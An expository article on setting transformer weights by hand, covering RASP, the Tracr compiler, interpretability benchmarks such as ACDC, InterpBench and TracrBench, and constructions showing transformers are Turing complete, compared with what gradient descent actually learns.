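# Hand-constructed transformer weights that implement algorithms, compared with what training finds

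## What it means to set a transformer's weights by hand

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It converts a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) into lists of numbers and passes those through a stack of layers that multiply and add. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they determine what the network computes. Training usually sets the weights. They start out random, and an optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on example data.

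A person can also choose a transformer's weights directly. The blog post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a small network in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its author set every weight in one evening so that the network would continue the string "aabaabaab…". Theorists have done the same on paper for tasks such as matching brackets, and *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives weights that make a transformer run arbitrary programs. A construction is a complete set of weights, chosen by reasoning, that makes a network compute a stated function.

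Constructions are attractive because they prove that a transformer can do a task. If someone writes down weights that sort lists, then transformers can sort lists. This doesn't show that a transformer trained on sorting would learn to sort, or that a trained one sorts in the same way.

### The parts a construction uses

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard recipes for setting weights by hand. In its account, the token at position i enters the network as the sum of two vectors, a token encoding that depends on the token and a positional encoding that depends on its position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps at each position. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back to it. Someone setting weights by hand can therefore treat the vector as a row of labelled memory slots.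 In the "aabaab" network, entries 1 to 5 hold the position, entries 6 and 7 hold the token, and entry 8 is free for a result.

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score of position j, as seen from position i, is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by the square root of the key's length. Softmax then turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to one:

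weight on j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The head's output at position i is the attention-weighted average of all the values. Language models add a causal mask, which drops every position after i from the average.

An MLP layer processes each position's vector separately. It applies one matrix, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), and applies a second matrix. A single layer can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, as x + ReLU(y − x), and with 2^m internal units it can compute any true/false function of m bits. Its output varies continuously with its input, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. Comparisons such as "is x greater than zero?" are therefore correct only if x stays some minimum distance from the threshold.

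A final matrix turns the last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A language model uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process. Intermediate tokens that it generates before the answer and then uses as input are called its scratchpad.

### RASP

Nobody wants to think in matrices for long. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed a small programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to attention heads and MLP layers. Three lines are enough to mark every token that repeats the one before it:

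```
prev     = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
prev_tok = aggregate(prev, tokens)
repeat   = (tokens == prev_tok)
```

The `select` line compares every key (here, each position's index) with every query (each position's index minus one) and returns a grid of true and false values. For each position, the `aggregate` line averages the values that the grid selects. Here the grid selects only one value, so averaging just copies it. With a grid that selects everything up to the current position, `aggregate` turns [10, 20, 30] into [10, 15, 20]. The last line is an elementwise operation, which handles each position separately. On the input "hello", it returns true at the second "l" and false everywhere else.

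A `select` and `aggregate` pair corresponds to an attention head, and elementwise operations correspond to MLP layers, so a RASP program also shows how many layers and heads suffice. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that in language models, every operation must also respect the causal mask, and the last entry of the output is the prediction of the next token. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

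RASP's grids mark each position as either selected or not, whereas softmax gives every position at least a little weight. Someone who sets weights by hand has to make softmax approximate that selection.

### A head that copies the previous token

Take a sequence of n positions and encode position i as a one-hot vector: n entries, with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. Let the key matrix copy this vector unchanged. Let the query matrix shift it by one place and multiply it by a number b, so that the query at position i has b in place i − 1 and zeros elsewhere (b absorbs the square-root constant). The score is then b for the previous position and 0 for all the others. Softmax gives the previous position a weight of

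e^b / (e^b + (n − 1)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−b))

For n = 10 and b = 10, the term (n − 1)e^(−b) is about 0.0004, and the weight is about 0.9996. The value matrix copies the token slots into free slots, so each position now holds an almost perfect copy of its predecessor's token, with 0.0004 of blur from the other nine positions. (The first position has no predecessor, and constructions commonly put a start marker there. Under a causal mask, early positions have fewer competitors, so the formula describes the worst case.)

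The blur grows with the sequence. To keep it below some error ε, b must satisfy

b ≥ ln(n − 1) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)

so for a fixed error b has to grow like log n.

| Length n | Weight on the previous token at b = 10 | b needed for a weight of 0.9996 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9996 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 14.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 19.3 |

The required b grows slowly with length, but no single b works for all lengths. Yang and colleagues show more generally that if the highest score exceeds all others by at least γ, the softmax weights differ from all-or-nothing weights by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total. Multiplying the queries by ln(8N)/γ keeps this difference to at most 1/4 for every length up to N. An MLP layer can then round a copied bit back to exactly 0 or 1.

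This is one reason hand-set weights tend to be large: softmax gives nearly all the weight to the selected positions only when the gaps between scores are wide. The weights also tend to be sparse, because each variable has its own slots and a matrix needs a non-zero entry only where it moves a value between slots. In the "aabaab" network, the matrix that produces queries, keys and values has 192 entries, of which only 16 are non-zero. Nine of those are 1024, and the other seven are 1 or −1. Each position splits its attention evenly between itself and its predecessor and averages their values, with "a" counting as 1 and "b" as −1. An average of 1 means the last two tokens were "aa" and a "b" comes next, while an average of 0 means an "a" comes next. The selected positions score about 362 higher than the rest, which is far more than a five-token window requires, but setting a large number by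 hand takes no extra effort. Training starts from random numbers in every entry and favours only correct output, so there is little reason to expect its weights to look like this, even where the algorithm is the same.

### Three questions

For a given task and architecture, one can ask whether any weights perform the task, whether training finds weights that compute the same function, and whether the trained network uses the same steps as the hand-constructed one.

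Existence is a matter of expressivity: whether some setting of an architecture's weights computes a given function. Written out for a function f, with T_θ for the transformer with weights θ:

there is a θ such that, for every input x, T_θ(x) = f(x)

Constructing one set of weights that works is enough to prove that a transformer architecture can implement an algorithm, while proving that it can't requires ruling out every possible setting of the weights. Whether the architecture can implement the algorithm doesn't depend on training data.

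Learnability is whether a stated training procedure, with stated data, reaches weights that compute the function. The statement has a different shape:

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples and the random start, training returns weights θ for which T_θ(x) = f(x) on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new inputs x

This claim is probabilistic in two ways, and it covers most inputs from some distribution rather than every input. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) explicitly separates implementing an algorithm from learning it. Its proof bounds the number of layers and units that suffice to implement "(though not necessarily learn)" the algorithm.

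Training can fail to find weights that solve a task even when the architecture can express a solution. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies a task in which several paths radiate from one node and the model must write out the path that ends at a given target. Earlier work had proved that ordinary language-model transformers can express the task, but after standard training they could only guess among the paths. Standard training gives the model the correct previous node at each step, so it can get every node after the first choice by looking up a single edge, and it never learns to find the right path. When Frydenlund hid some of those previous nodes, or trained on branching trees, the same architecture could learn small versions of the task.

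Sometimes the training data do not determine the weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for *ALTA*, a language and compiler that builds on RASP. If part of a program can be removed without changing any prediction on the training set, some weights in the compiled network can vary freely without changing those predictions. In the copying head, for example, if no training sequence has more than ten tokens, the data do not determine the query for position eleven. A person building the head by hand can fill in that entry correctly because they know the rule.

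This is why researchers are interested in length generalization, which means correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. It is the nearest experimental counterpart to "for every input". Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32, tested them up to 256, and compared the results with the predictions of seven theories. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, which tend to rest on constructions. All six theories that apply to bracket matching with limited nesting predict that it is easy. The transformers learned it at the sizes they trained on but failed at longer ones, even though the test required only one success among five random starts, a much weaker standard than "with high probability".

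Part of the gap between what can be constructed and what training finds can be proved. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that, on long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many input strings where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Functions with no such strings are unlearnable at those lengths, even when a construction for them exists. A construction can still help to bound how many examples training needs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) derives such a bound from the probability that random weights happen to implement a given construction.

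A network's mechanism is the series of intermediate steps by which it gets from input to output. Two networks can agree on every input and still work differently, so identifying the mechanism requires looking inside the network. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on a counting task to reproduce both the answers and the attention patterns of their RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns matched the program's. This shows that gradient descent can find the mechanism when the training targets include the attention patterns. They report that ordinary training finds the RASP solution "occasionally".

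### What a construction takes for granted

Whether transformers can do X also depends on what counts as a transformer. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) tabulates published claims with separate columns for precision and attention type. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, state the main results in terms of circuits. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, a function that AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute.

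| Attention | Bits of precision | Scratchpad steps | What the network can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position | any | none | at most AC⁰ |
| Softmax | constant | none | at most AC⁰ |
| Softmax | about log n | none | at most TC⁰ |
| Softmax | about log n | about log n | at most TC⁰ |
| Hard, averaging ties | about log n | polynomial in n | exactly the polynomial-time problems |
| Softmax | about log n | unlimited | anything a Turing machine can |

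Precision matters because an even average over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at any fixed number of bits once n is large. Precision also limits positional encodings. The copying head could avoid one-hot positions by using the score 2(i − 1)j − j², which peaks at j = i − 1 and needs only a handful of slots at any length, but it would then have to store numbers as large as n². *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that fixed precision cannot represent many of the special encodings in earlier proofs.

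Hard attention is an idealisation in which a head puts all its weight on the best-scoring position or positions. It simplifies proofs, but the results can mislead. A head that must pick a single position cannot average, so theories that assume such heads imply that a transformer cannot decide whether most bits in a string are 1. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers that learned to do this, and they continued to do it on longer strings.

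Real transformers also apply layer normalization, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. This disturbs the chosen slot values, and the compilers of Lindner and colleagues and Shaw and colleagues leave it out. One workaround in the *Cookbook* is to store every number next to its negative, so that the mean is already zero and only the scale changes. Layer normalization can also add expressive power. Without it, and with bounded positional encodings, changing one input token moves any output value by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the input length. An idealised version of layer normalization, without the small constant that practical versions add for stability, can magnify this difference so that it no longer shrinks with n.

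One-hot positions need one slot per token, so the copying head is really a family of networks, one for each maximum length. Yang and colleagues accept such families but want the growth in size stated, along with the amount of computation needed to find the weights. With no limit on that computation, a family of networks could answer questions that no computer program can. Unlimited width has a similar effect because a wide enough network can gather the whole input at one position and compute the answer entirely in an MLP layer.

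A scratchpad makes the most difference to what a transformer can compute, because each token the model writes gives it another pass through all its layers. The effect depends on how many tokens it writes. With about log n steps, the model is still limited to TC⁰, but with polynomially many it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

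## Tracr: compiling a program into weights with a known mechanism

Constructing weights by hand is manageable for one copying head but tedious for a program with a dozen operations. Tracr automates the work. It takes a RASP program, a vocabulary and a maximum input length, and returns the weights of a decoder-only transformer, the type that most language models use.

Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Tracr for mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to try to work out its algorithm. Researchers have trouble checking their answers for a trained network because nobody knows its true algorithm, but for a compiled network they can check them against the source code.

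### From program to weights

The running example in the Tracr paper is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position it computes the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" it returns [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. Tracr compiles it in six steps.

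Tracr first traces the program into a graph. The graph starts from `tokens` and `indices`, has a node for every operation, and ends at the output, `frac_prevs`.

Next the compiler lists the values that each node can take. The vocabulary and input length are finite, so the lists are too. `is_x` can only be 0 or 1, and on inputs of up to three tokens `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiler needs these lists because a one-hot variable takes up one dimension for each possible value. The lists contain every value that occurs in practice, and sometimes extra ones.

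The third step turns each node into a block of a transformer, independently of the other nodes. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. If the input and output are one-hot, the block is a lookup table. If they are numbers, the block's first matrix sorts the input into buckets around the values on the list, and its second matrix assigns an output to each bucket. A `select` becomes the combined query and key matrix of an attention head, and the matching `aggregate` becomes that head's combined value and output matrix.

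Tracr writes these blocks in an intermediate language called Craft, which has the same role as assembly language in an ordinary compiler. Craft labels every dimension of a vector space, so the code can specify a matrix that reads from `tokens:x` and writes to `is_x` without using row and column numbers until the end.

The attention block for `prevs` is a scaled-up version of the copying head. Its matrix gives a score of 1 to every pair of positions where the key comes no later than the query, and 0 to every other pair. Tracr then multiplies the scores by 100. For the query at "c" in "xacx", the first three tokens score 100 and the last scores 0, so softmax gives the first three a weight of 1/3 each and the last a negligible weight. RASP allows a selector to pick nothing, but softmax weights always add up to one, so Tracr puts a start token with a score of 50 in front of the input. This token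 receives almost no attention if the selector picks anything, and nearly all of it if the selector picks nothing.

Fourth, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers. Its transformers alternate between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The compiler finds the longest path from the input to each node, which gives an upper bound on the layer the node needs, and then merges blocks that can run in parallel. The result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary. In `frac_prevs`, an MLP has to compute `is_x` before a head can average it, so the compiled model has four layers, and the first (attention) and last (MLP) do nothing.

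Fifth, the compiler builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own dimensions, which no other variable may use at any layer. Finally, it converts the Craft description into ordinary weight matrices by merging the blocks that share a layer, splitting the combined attention matrices into separate query, key, value and output matrices, and adjusting the shapes to fit.

The residual stream of the compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the one-hot token, the one-hot position, and a constant 1 that other layers can use. The program's two variables take up one dimension each. On "xacx" the contents are as follows (the start token is left out):

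| Dimensions | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:…` (one-hot) | x | a | c | x | Input embedding |
| `indices:…` (one-hot) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Input embedding |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Input embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

Anyone who prints the activations can follow the whole computation from this table.

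A second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each token, it counts the smaller tokens to find the token's position in the sorted list, and then a second head moves the token there. Attention computes averages, not counts, so Tracr uses the start token to get the count. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the start token and w selected tokens gives the start token a weight of 1/(1 + w). The head outputs this weight, and the next MLP layer converts it to w.

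### What the compiler rules out

Tracr accepts only part of RASP. The programmer must mark each variable as categorical, which Tracr stores as a one-hot vector, or numerical, which it stores as the value of a single entry. Keys and queries must be categorical. An attention head can average numerical values over many tokens, but it can move a categorical value only if it selects a single token. Every input must begin with a start token, and the compiled transformer has no layer normalization.

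Tracr also rejects most programs that combine two selectors with "and" or "or". Suppose each selector gives scores of 0 or 1. Adding their matrices gives a score of 2 where both apply and at most 1 elsewhere, so after scaling, softmax picks exactly the tokens that satisfy both, as "and" requires. For "or", a token that satisfies one selector should get as much attention as a token that satisfies both, but it scores 1 against 2, so after scaling it gets almost no attention. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other attention matrix solves this problem when the selectors use separate variables, unless the selectors have a very restricted form.

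A programmer can get around this by building a variable for every pair of values and then selecting on the pairs. Two variables with 10 values each then need 100 dimensions. The extra variables also need additional MLP layers, so a selector in the program would no longer correspond to exactly one head in the network. For both reasons, the compiler does not do this automatically, although programmers can do it themselves. Tracr still compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, including a checker for nested brackets of several kinds, after a few of the programs were rewritten.

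Other limits come from RASP itself. A RASP program returns a definite value at each position, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. Many components of real language models only nudge some of those probabilities up or down, which RASP cannot express.

### Squeezing the residual stream

Compiled models are easy to read because each variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions. Their features share directions, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to force compiled models to do the same.

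A single matrix W, with D rows and d columns, compresses the residual stream from its original size D to a smaller size d. When a layer writes a vector h, the network stores hW, and a later layer reads it back as hWWᵀ. Every h would be recovered exactly only if WWᵀ were the D × D identity matrix. Since WWᵀ has rank at most d, it can't be the identity, so some variables must be lost or mixed together.

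The team froze all the compiled weights and trained only W, to minimise the sum of two terms:

error in the final output + Σ over layers (compiled layer's output − compressed layer's output)²

The second term rewards the compressed model for keeping to the original steps.

For `frac_prevs`, six dimensions worked about as well as the original 14, and performance fell with fewer. When W compressed the model to eight dimensions, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` had mostly separate dimensions, though `is_x` and `tokens:x`, which carry almost the same information, partly overlapped. The entries for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared because the program doesn't need to distinguish those tokens. The position entries overlapped, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most,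 didn't separate the useful variables from the useless ones like this.

For the sorting program, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). The team traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

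Gradient descent changed how the network represented a variable even though every compiled weight was frozen and the loss rewarded matching each layer. Ordinary training is far less constrained, so it is even less likely to end up with the steps a programmer had in mind. The change also makes compression less useful for the compiler, because the labels on a compressed model may no longer be true.

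### Testing methods on a known answer

The first substantial use of Tracr by others was in circuit discovery. A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that produces some behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the activation that passes through with a different one and measures how much the network's output changes. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The connections that remain at the end form the proposed circuit.

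The replacement can be zero or the activation from a different input. The researchers tried both on two compiled programs, `frac_prevs` (whose true circuit has 10 connections) and a program that reverses a list (15 connections). They also tried both on language models, using circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks: completing Python documentation, choosing a later year in phrases such as "from 1517 to 15…", and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model reads that John and Mary went shopping and that Mary then gave some milk to someone, and it has to supply the name "John". The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the method perfectly separates the circuit's connections from the rest and about 0.5 for guessing.

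| Task | Network | Activation from another input | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | Compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list | Compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Python documentation | Trained | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Later year | Trained | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | Trained | 0.869 | 0.539 |

With activations set to zero, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, but on the trained models zeros did worse in every case. Someone who had tuned the method on compiled models alone would have chosen the wrong setting for the trained networks that people want to understand. The comparison is a little uneven, since ACDC measured changes in output by squared distance on the compiled models and by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) on the trained ones. With task-specific measures on the trained models, zeros did worse less consistently.

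Swapping in activations from another input also can't reveal a component that depends only on position, because positions are the same in every input. Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the positional encodings in the other input to find such components.

Two compiled programs make a small test set, and writing more takes time because RASP forces programmers to think in an unfamiliar way. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to get language models to do the writing. They chose 121 simple algorithms, such as replacing each element with the parity of its index, and checked each answer in five steps:

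1. The program runs without errors.
2. Its outputs match an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator.
4. It compiles.
5. The compiled transformer also gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

An early 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. They set aside 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested several models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo did best, solving 57, mostly easy ones, with five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, and the researchers attributed its weaker results in RASP to the small amount of RASP in its training data. Those models are now long out of date, but the collection is still useful. Most of its programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

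A compiler can also supply training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to reconstruct each program from its weights. Each input token contained one weight matrix, along with the matrix's shape, type and place in the network. The design came from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but took weights as input instead of sound.

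The decompiler exactly reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs. Of its outputs, 91% compiled and 73% computed the same function as the original. When the researchers gave it the correct beginning of the program at every step, exact matches rose to 30%, but only 41% of the outputs computed the right function. They suggest that a decompiler that continues from its own earlier lines can keep the rest of the program consistent with them.

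The 73% figure measures whether the function matches, and many random programs compute the same function. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset. The 26% figure probably understates how often the mechanism was recovered. Some mismatches are trivial, such as taking the absolute value of a count where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. Different programs can also compile to identical weights, in which case no decompiler can determine which one the programmer wrote.

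The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile, and its only inputs were Tracr's sparse matrices. Other researchers have tried to recover programs from trained transformers, which is much harder.

Tracr's labels also let researchers keep the computation fixed and change only its description. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the example of a model that detects whether the previous token is A and the current one is B. If a researcher's list of variables includes "AB detected", a weighted sum can read off the answer. If the list has only "previous is A" and "current is B", neither is enough alone, and the researcher has to measure their product. *Mechanistic Tomography* studies this with three compiled programs over the symbols A, B and C. In a trained model, the right list of variables is not given, so a mechanism can look like a simple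 sum or like an interaction depending on which variables the researcher chooses.

### Are compiled weights too clean?

In a Tracr model, most weights and activations are zero, no two features share a direction, and the task uses only a small part of the available activations. A method for finding circuits might do well on such a model just by picking out the nonzero components, then fail on a trained network, where all the components are nonzero.

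Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that an interpretability method that works on Tracr models may fail on trained ones. But they argue that any method good enough for trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so compiled models are suitable for testing methods, though not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues similarly call success on compiled models a "minimum bar".

The ACDC results are a problem for this argument. Swapping in activations from another input worked well on all three tasks that used trained models and badly on both compiled models. Lindner and colleagues had already noted that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. Failure on a compiled model is therefore a reason to examine a method more closely, but not enough to reject it.

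In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine a known mechanism with weights found by gradient descent. They trained new networks but forced each one to adopt the circuit of a compiled model. To do this, they used interchange interventions, which run a network on one input while replacing one component's activation with the one it would have on another input. For example, suppose we run the compiled `frac_prevs` model on "xacx" but replace the output of the first MLP layer with that layer's output on "aaaa". `is_x` is now 0 everywhere, so the model should return zeros. A new network with the same circuit should also return zeros after the same swap in the corresponding component.

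An earlier method, interchange intervention training, penalises the new network whenever its output after a swap differs from the compiled model's. It never swaps the activations of components that don't correspond to anything in the compiled model, so these can still contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty to prevent this. They swap the activation of a component outside the circuit and penalise the network if it no longer gives the correct answer to the original input. A third penalty covers ordinary mistakes made without swaps. They also gave the new networks up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually has one or two, so that some heads would be outside the circuit.

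As in Weiss and colleagues' experiment with attention patterns, the training signal includes the mechanism as well as the answers.

Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 come from compiled programs (59 of them from TracrBench) and one has a simplified, hand-coded version of the indirect object circuit. The main evaluation covers 16 of the compiled programs and the indirect object network. Components outside the circuit often affected the output without the second penalty, but almost never with it. In the worst case with the penalty, swapping one outside component in the `frac_prevs` network changed the output 9% of the time.

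To see whether the networks were realistic, the researchers compared them with networks they had trained normally on the same tasks. For `frac_prevs`, they compared weight distributions. For five tasks, they also ran ACDC, disabled everything it rejected, and checked whether accuracy varied with the threshold in the same way in both kinds of network.

| Network | Divergence from ordinary weights (lower is closer) | Correlation with ordinary accuracy (higher is closer) |
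|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with all three penalties | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained without the second penalty | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By both measures, the new networks are much closer to ordinary networks than compiled networks are. The strict version is slightly further from ordinary networks than the loose version, but the researchers consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

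They then compared five methods of circuit discovery on the 16 networks. In earlier tests, ACDC had performed about as well as subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. On these networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). It also beat edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients. But a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

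This ranking may be partly due to how the researchers trained the networks. They trained each network until it passed every test on the validation data, and found afterwards that the gradients had become very small. Subnetwork probing and the simpler form of attribution patching both depend on gradients, so they may have been at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on an ordinary network.

Circuits that people find by hand are an unreliable alternative to compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues checked the published indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and found that some components outside it affect the output more than some inside it. The reference circuit omits the first MLP layer because the original analysis didn't study it, but swapping that layer changed the output 99.9% of the time.

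The circuits in InterpBench are not completely certain either. They hold up when someone swaps activations or replaces a single component's activation with its average. But when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the circuit mattered. In one network, which compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, the median outside component changed the output 75% of the time. Zeroing can put a network in a state it would never normally reach, so this result may be weak evidence about the circuit. The results of replacing all the outside components with their averages at once are harder to dismiss. Accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On `frac_prevs`, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the original, accuracy fell to zero. It was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is generous for a fraction between 0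 and 1.

Components may also be redundant, so that disabling any one of them has no effect unless others are disabled too. For the 69 networks they added later, the researchers changed the second penalty to swap about half of the outside components at once, which discourages this redundancy.

The networks are also tiny, and each does only one thing. A language model does many things with the same weights, which is probably why its features have to share directions. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating such features, because their networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

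InterpBench's weights come from gradient descent, but a programmer still chose the mechanism. InterpBench shows that gradient descent can produce realistic-looking weights that run a chosen algorithm when the training loss requires it. The ordinary networks in the comparison have similar weights and accuracy curves, but nobody established which algorithm they run. A method that finds every circuit in InterpBench could still miss the kind of circuit that training tends to produce when the loss doesn't specify an algorithm.

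In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the same technique to study how to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of 10 numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and inspect the result, and two count duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with different weights and architectures but the same intended algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone was almost no help in identifying which program a network came from.

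Their method takes a network, a variant of that network, and a second network to compare it with. It measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's, and asks whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network. If both networks use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time. If p is the fraction of comparisons in which it happens, the score is

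congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 when p is one half, and 0 when the network is always closer to its own variant. Networks from the same program scored high. Networks from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to pick up how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are identical.

After checking the method on networks with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva applied it to trained language models doing the indirect object task. Earlier analyses by hand had found that models in the Pythia family share one circuit and that GPT-2 small and medium share a different one. The scores agreed with those analyses, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models came out closer to GPT-2 than expected, and the researchers aren't sure why, though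 they could have found the answer in the source code if the networks had been compiled.

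## Transformers built to run any program

Tracr produces a new network for every program, and its programs can't contain loops that run until some condition holds. Other researchers have built transformers that work as interpreters, where the weights stay the same and the program is part of the input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so an interpreter has to run them repeatedly, either by writing tokens and reading them back or by feeding its final vectors back in as input.

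The usual standard for "any program" is the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, a head over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules determine the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move from the current state and the symbol under the head. A class of networks is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, it contains a network that gives the same results.

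### Simulating a Turing machine

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that transformers are Turing complete. Its network generates one vector for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. The vector holds the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its last move. These have finitely many combinations, so the vector works like a token. The network works out the one tape symbol it needs from the earlier vectors, without ever storing the tape.

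A small example comes from Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*. The machine checks whether brackets match. It scans right for a closing bracket, goes back to the nearest opening one, replaces both with stars and resumes scanning. On the input "()", between the end markers B and E, it starts like this:

| Step | State | Head position | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
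| 0 | Start | 0 | B | B | +1 |
| 1 | Scan right | 1 | ( | ( | +1 |
| 2 | Scan right | 2 | ) | * | −1 |
| 3 | Find match | 1 | ( | * | +1 |
| 4 | Scan right | 2 | * | * | +1 |

Suppose the network has the vectors for steps 0 to 3 and must compute the one for step 4. The construction of Pérez and colleagues does this in three layers. The first layer's MLP applies the rule table to every earlier step, which gives the next state and recovers what the machine wrote and how it moved. An attention head in the second layer adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the machine is now over cell 2. A head in the third layer attends to the most recent step at which the machine was over cell 2, which is step 2, and copies the symbol it wrote then, a star. If the machine has never visited the cell, the symbol is a blank. Their machines begin by walking across the whole input, so every input symbol is in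 the history before the main computation starts.

These three layers, plus one more that encodes the input, are enough for any Turing machine. The vectors need 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries for a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, which is 43 for six states and five symbols.

### Something always has to grow

This network differs from trained transformers. It uses hard attention that averages ties, an idealisation that *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) traces to Pérez and colleagues. It scores a key by how close its dot product with the query is to zero. Its positional encoding contains i, 1/i and 1/i², and it calculates with exact fractions.

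The exact fractions matter most, because with a fixed number of bits a positional encoding can take only finitely many values. Adding it then has the same effect as using a larger alphabet without positions. Pérez and colleagues showed that without positions, their network's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols. The output is therefore the same for "aabb" and "aaabbb", so the network can't compute whether the number of a's is even.

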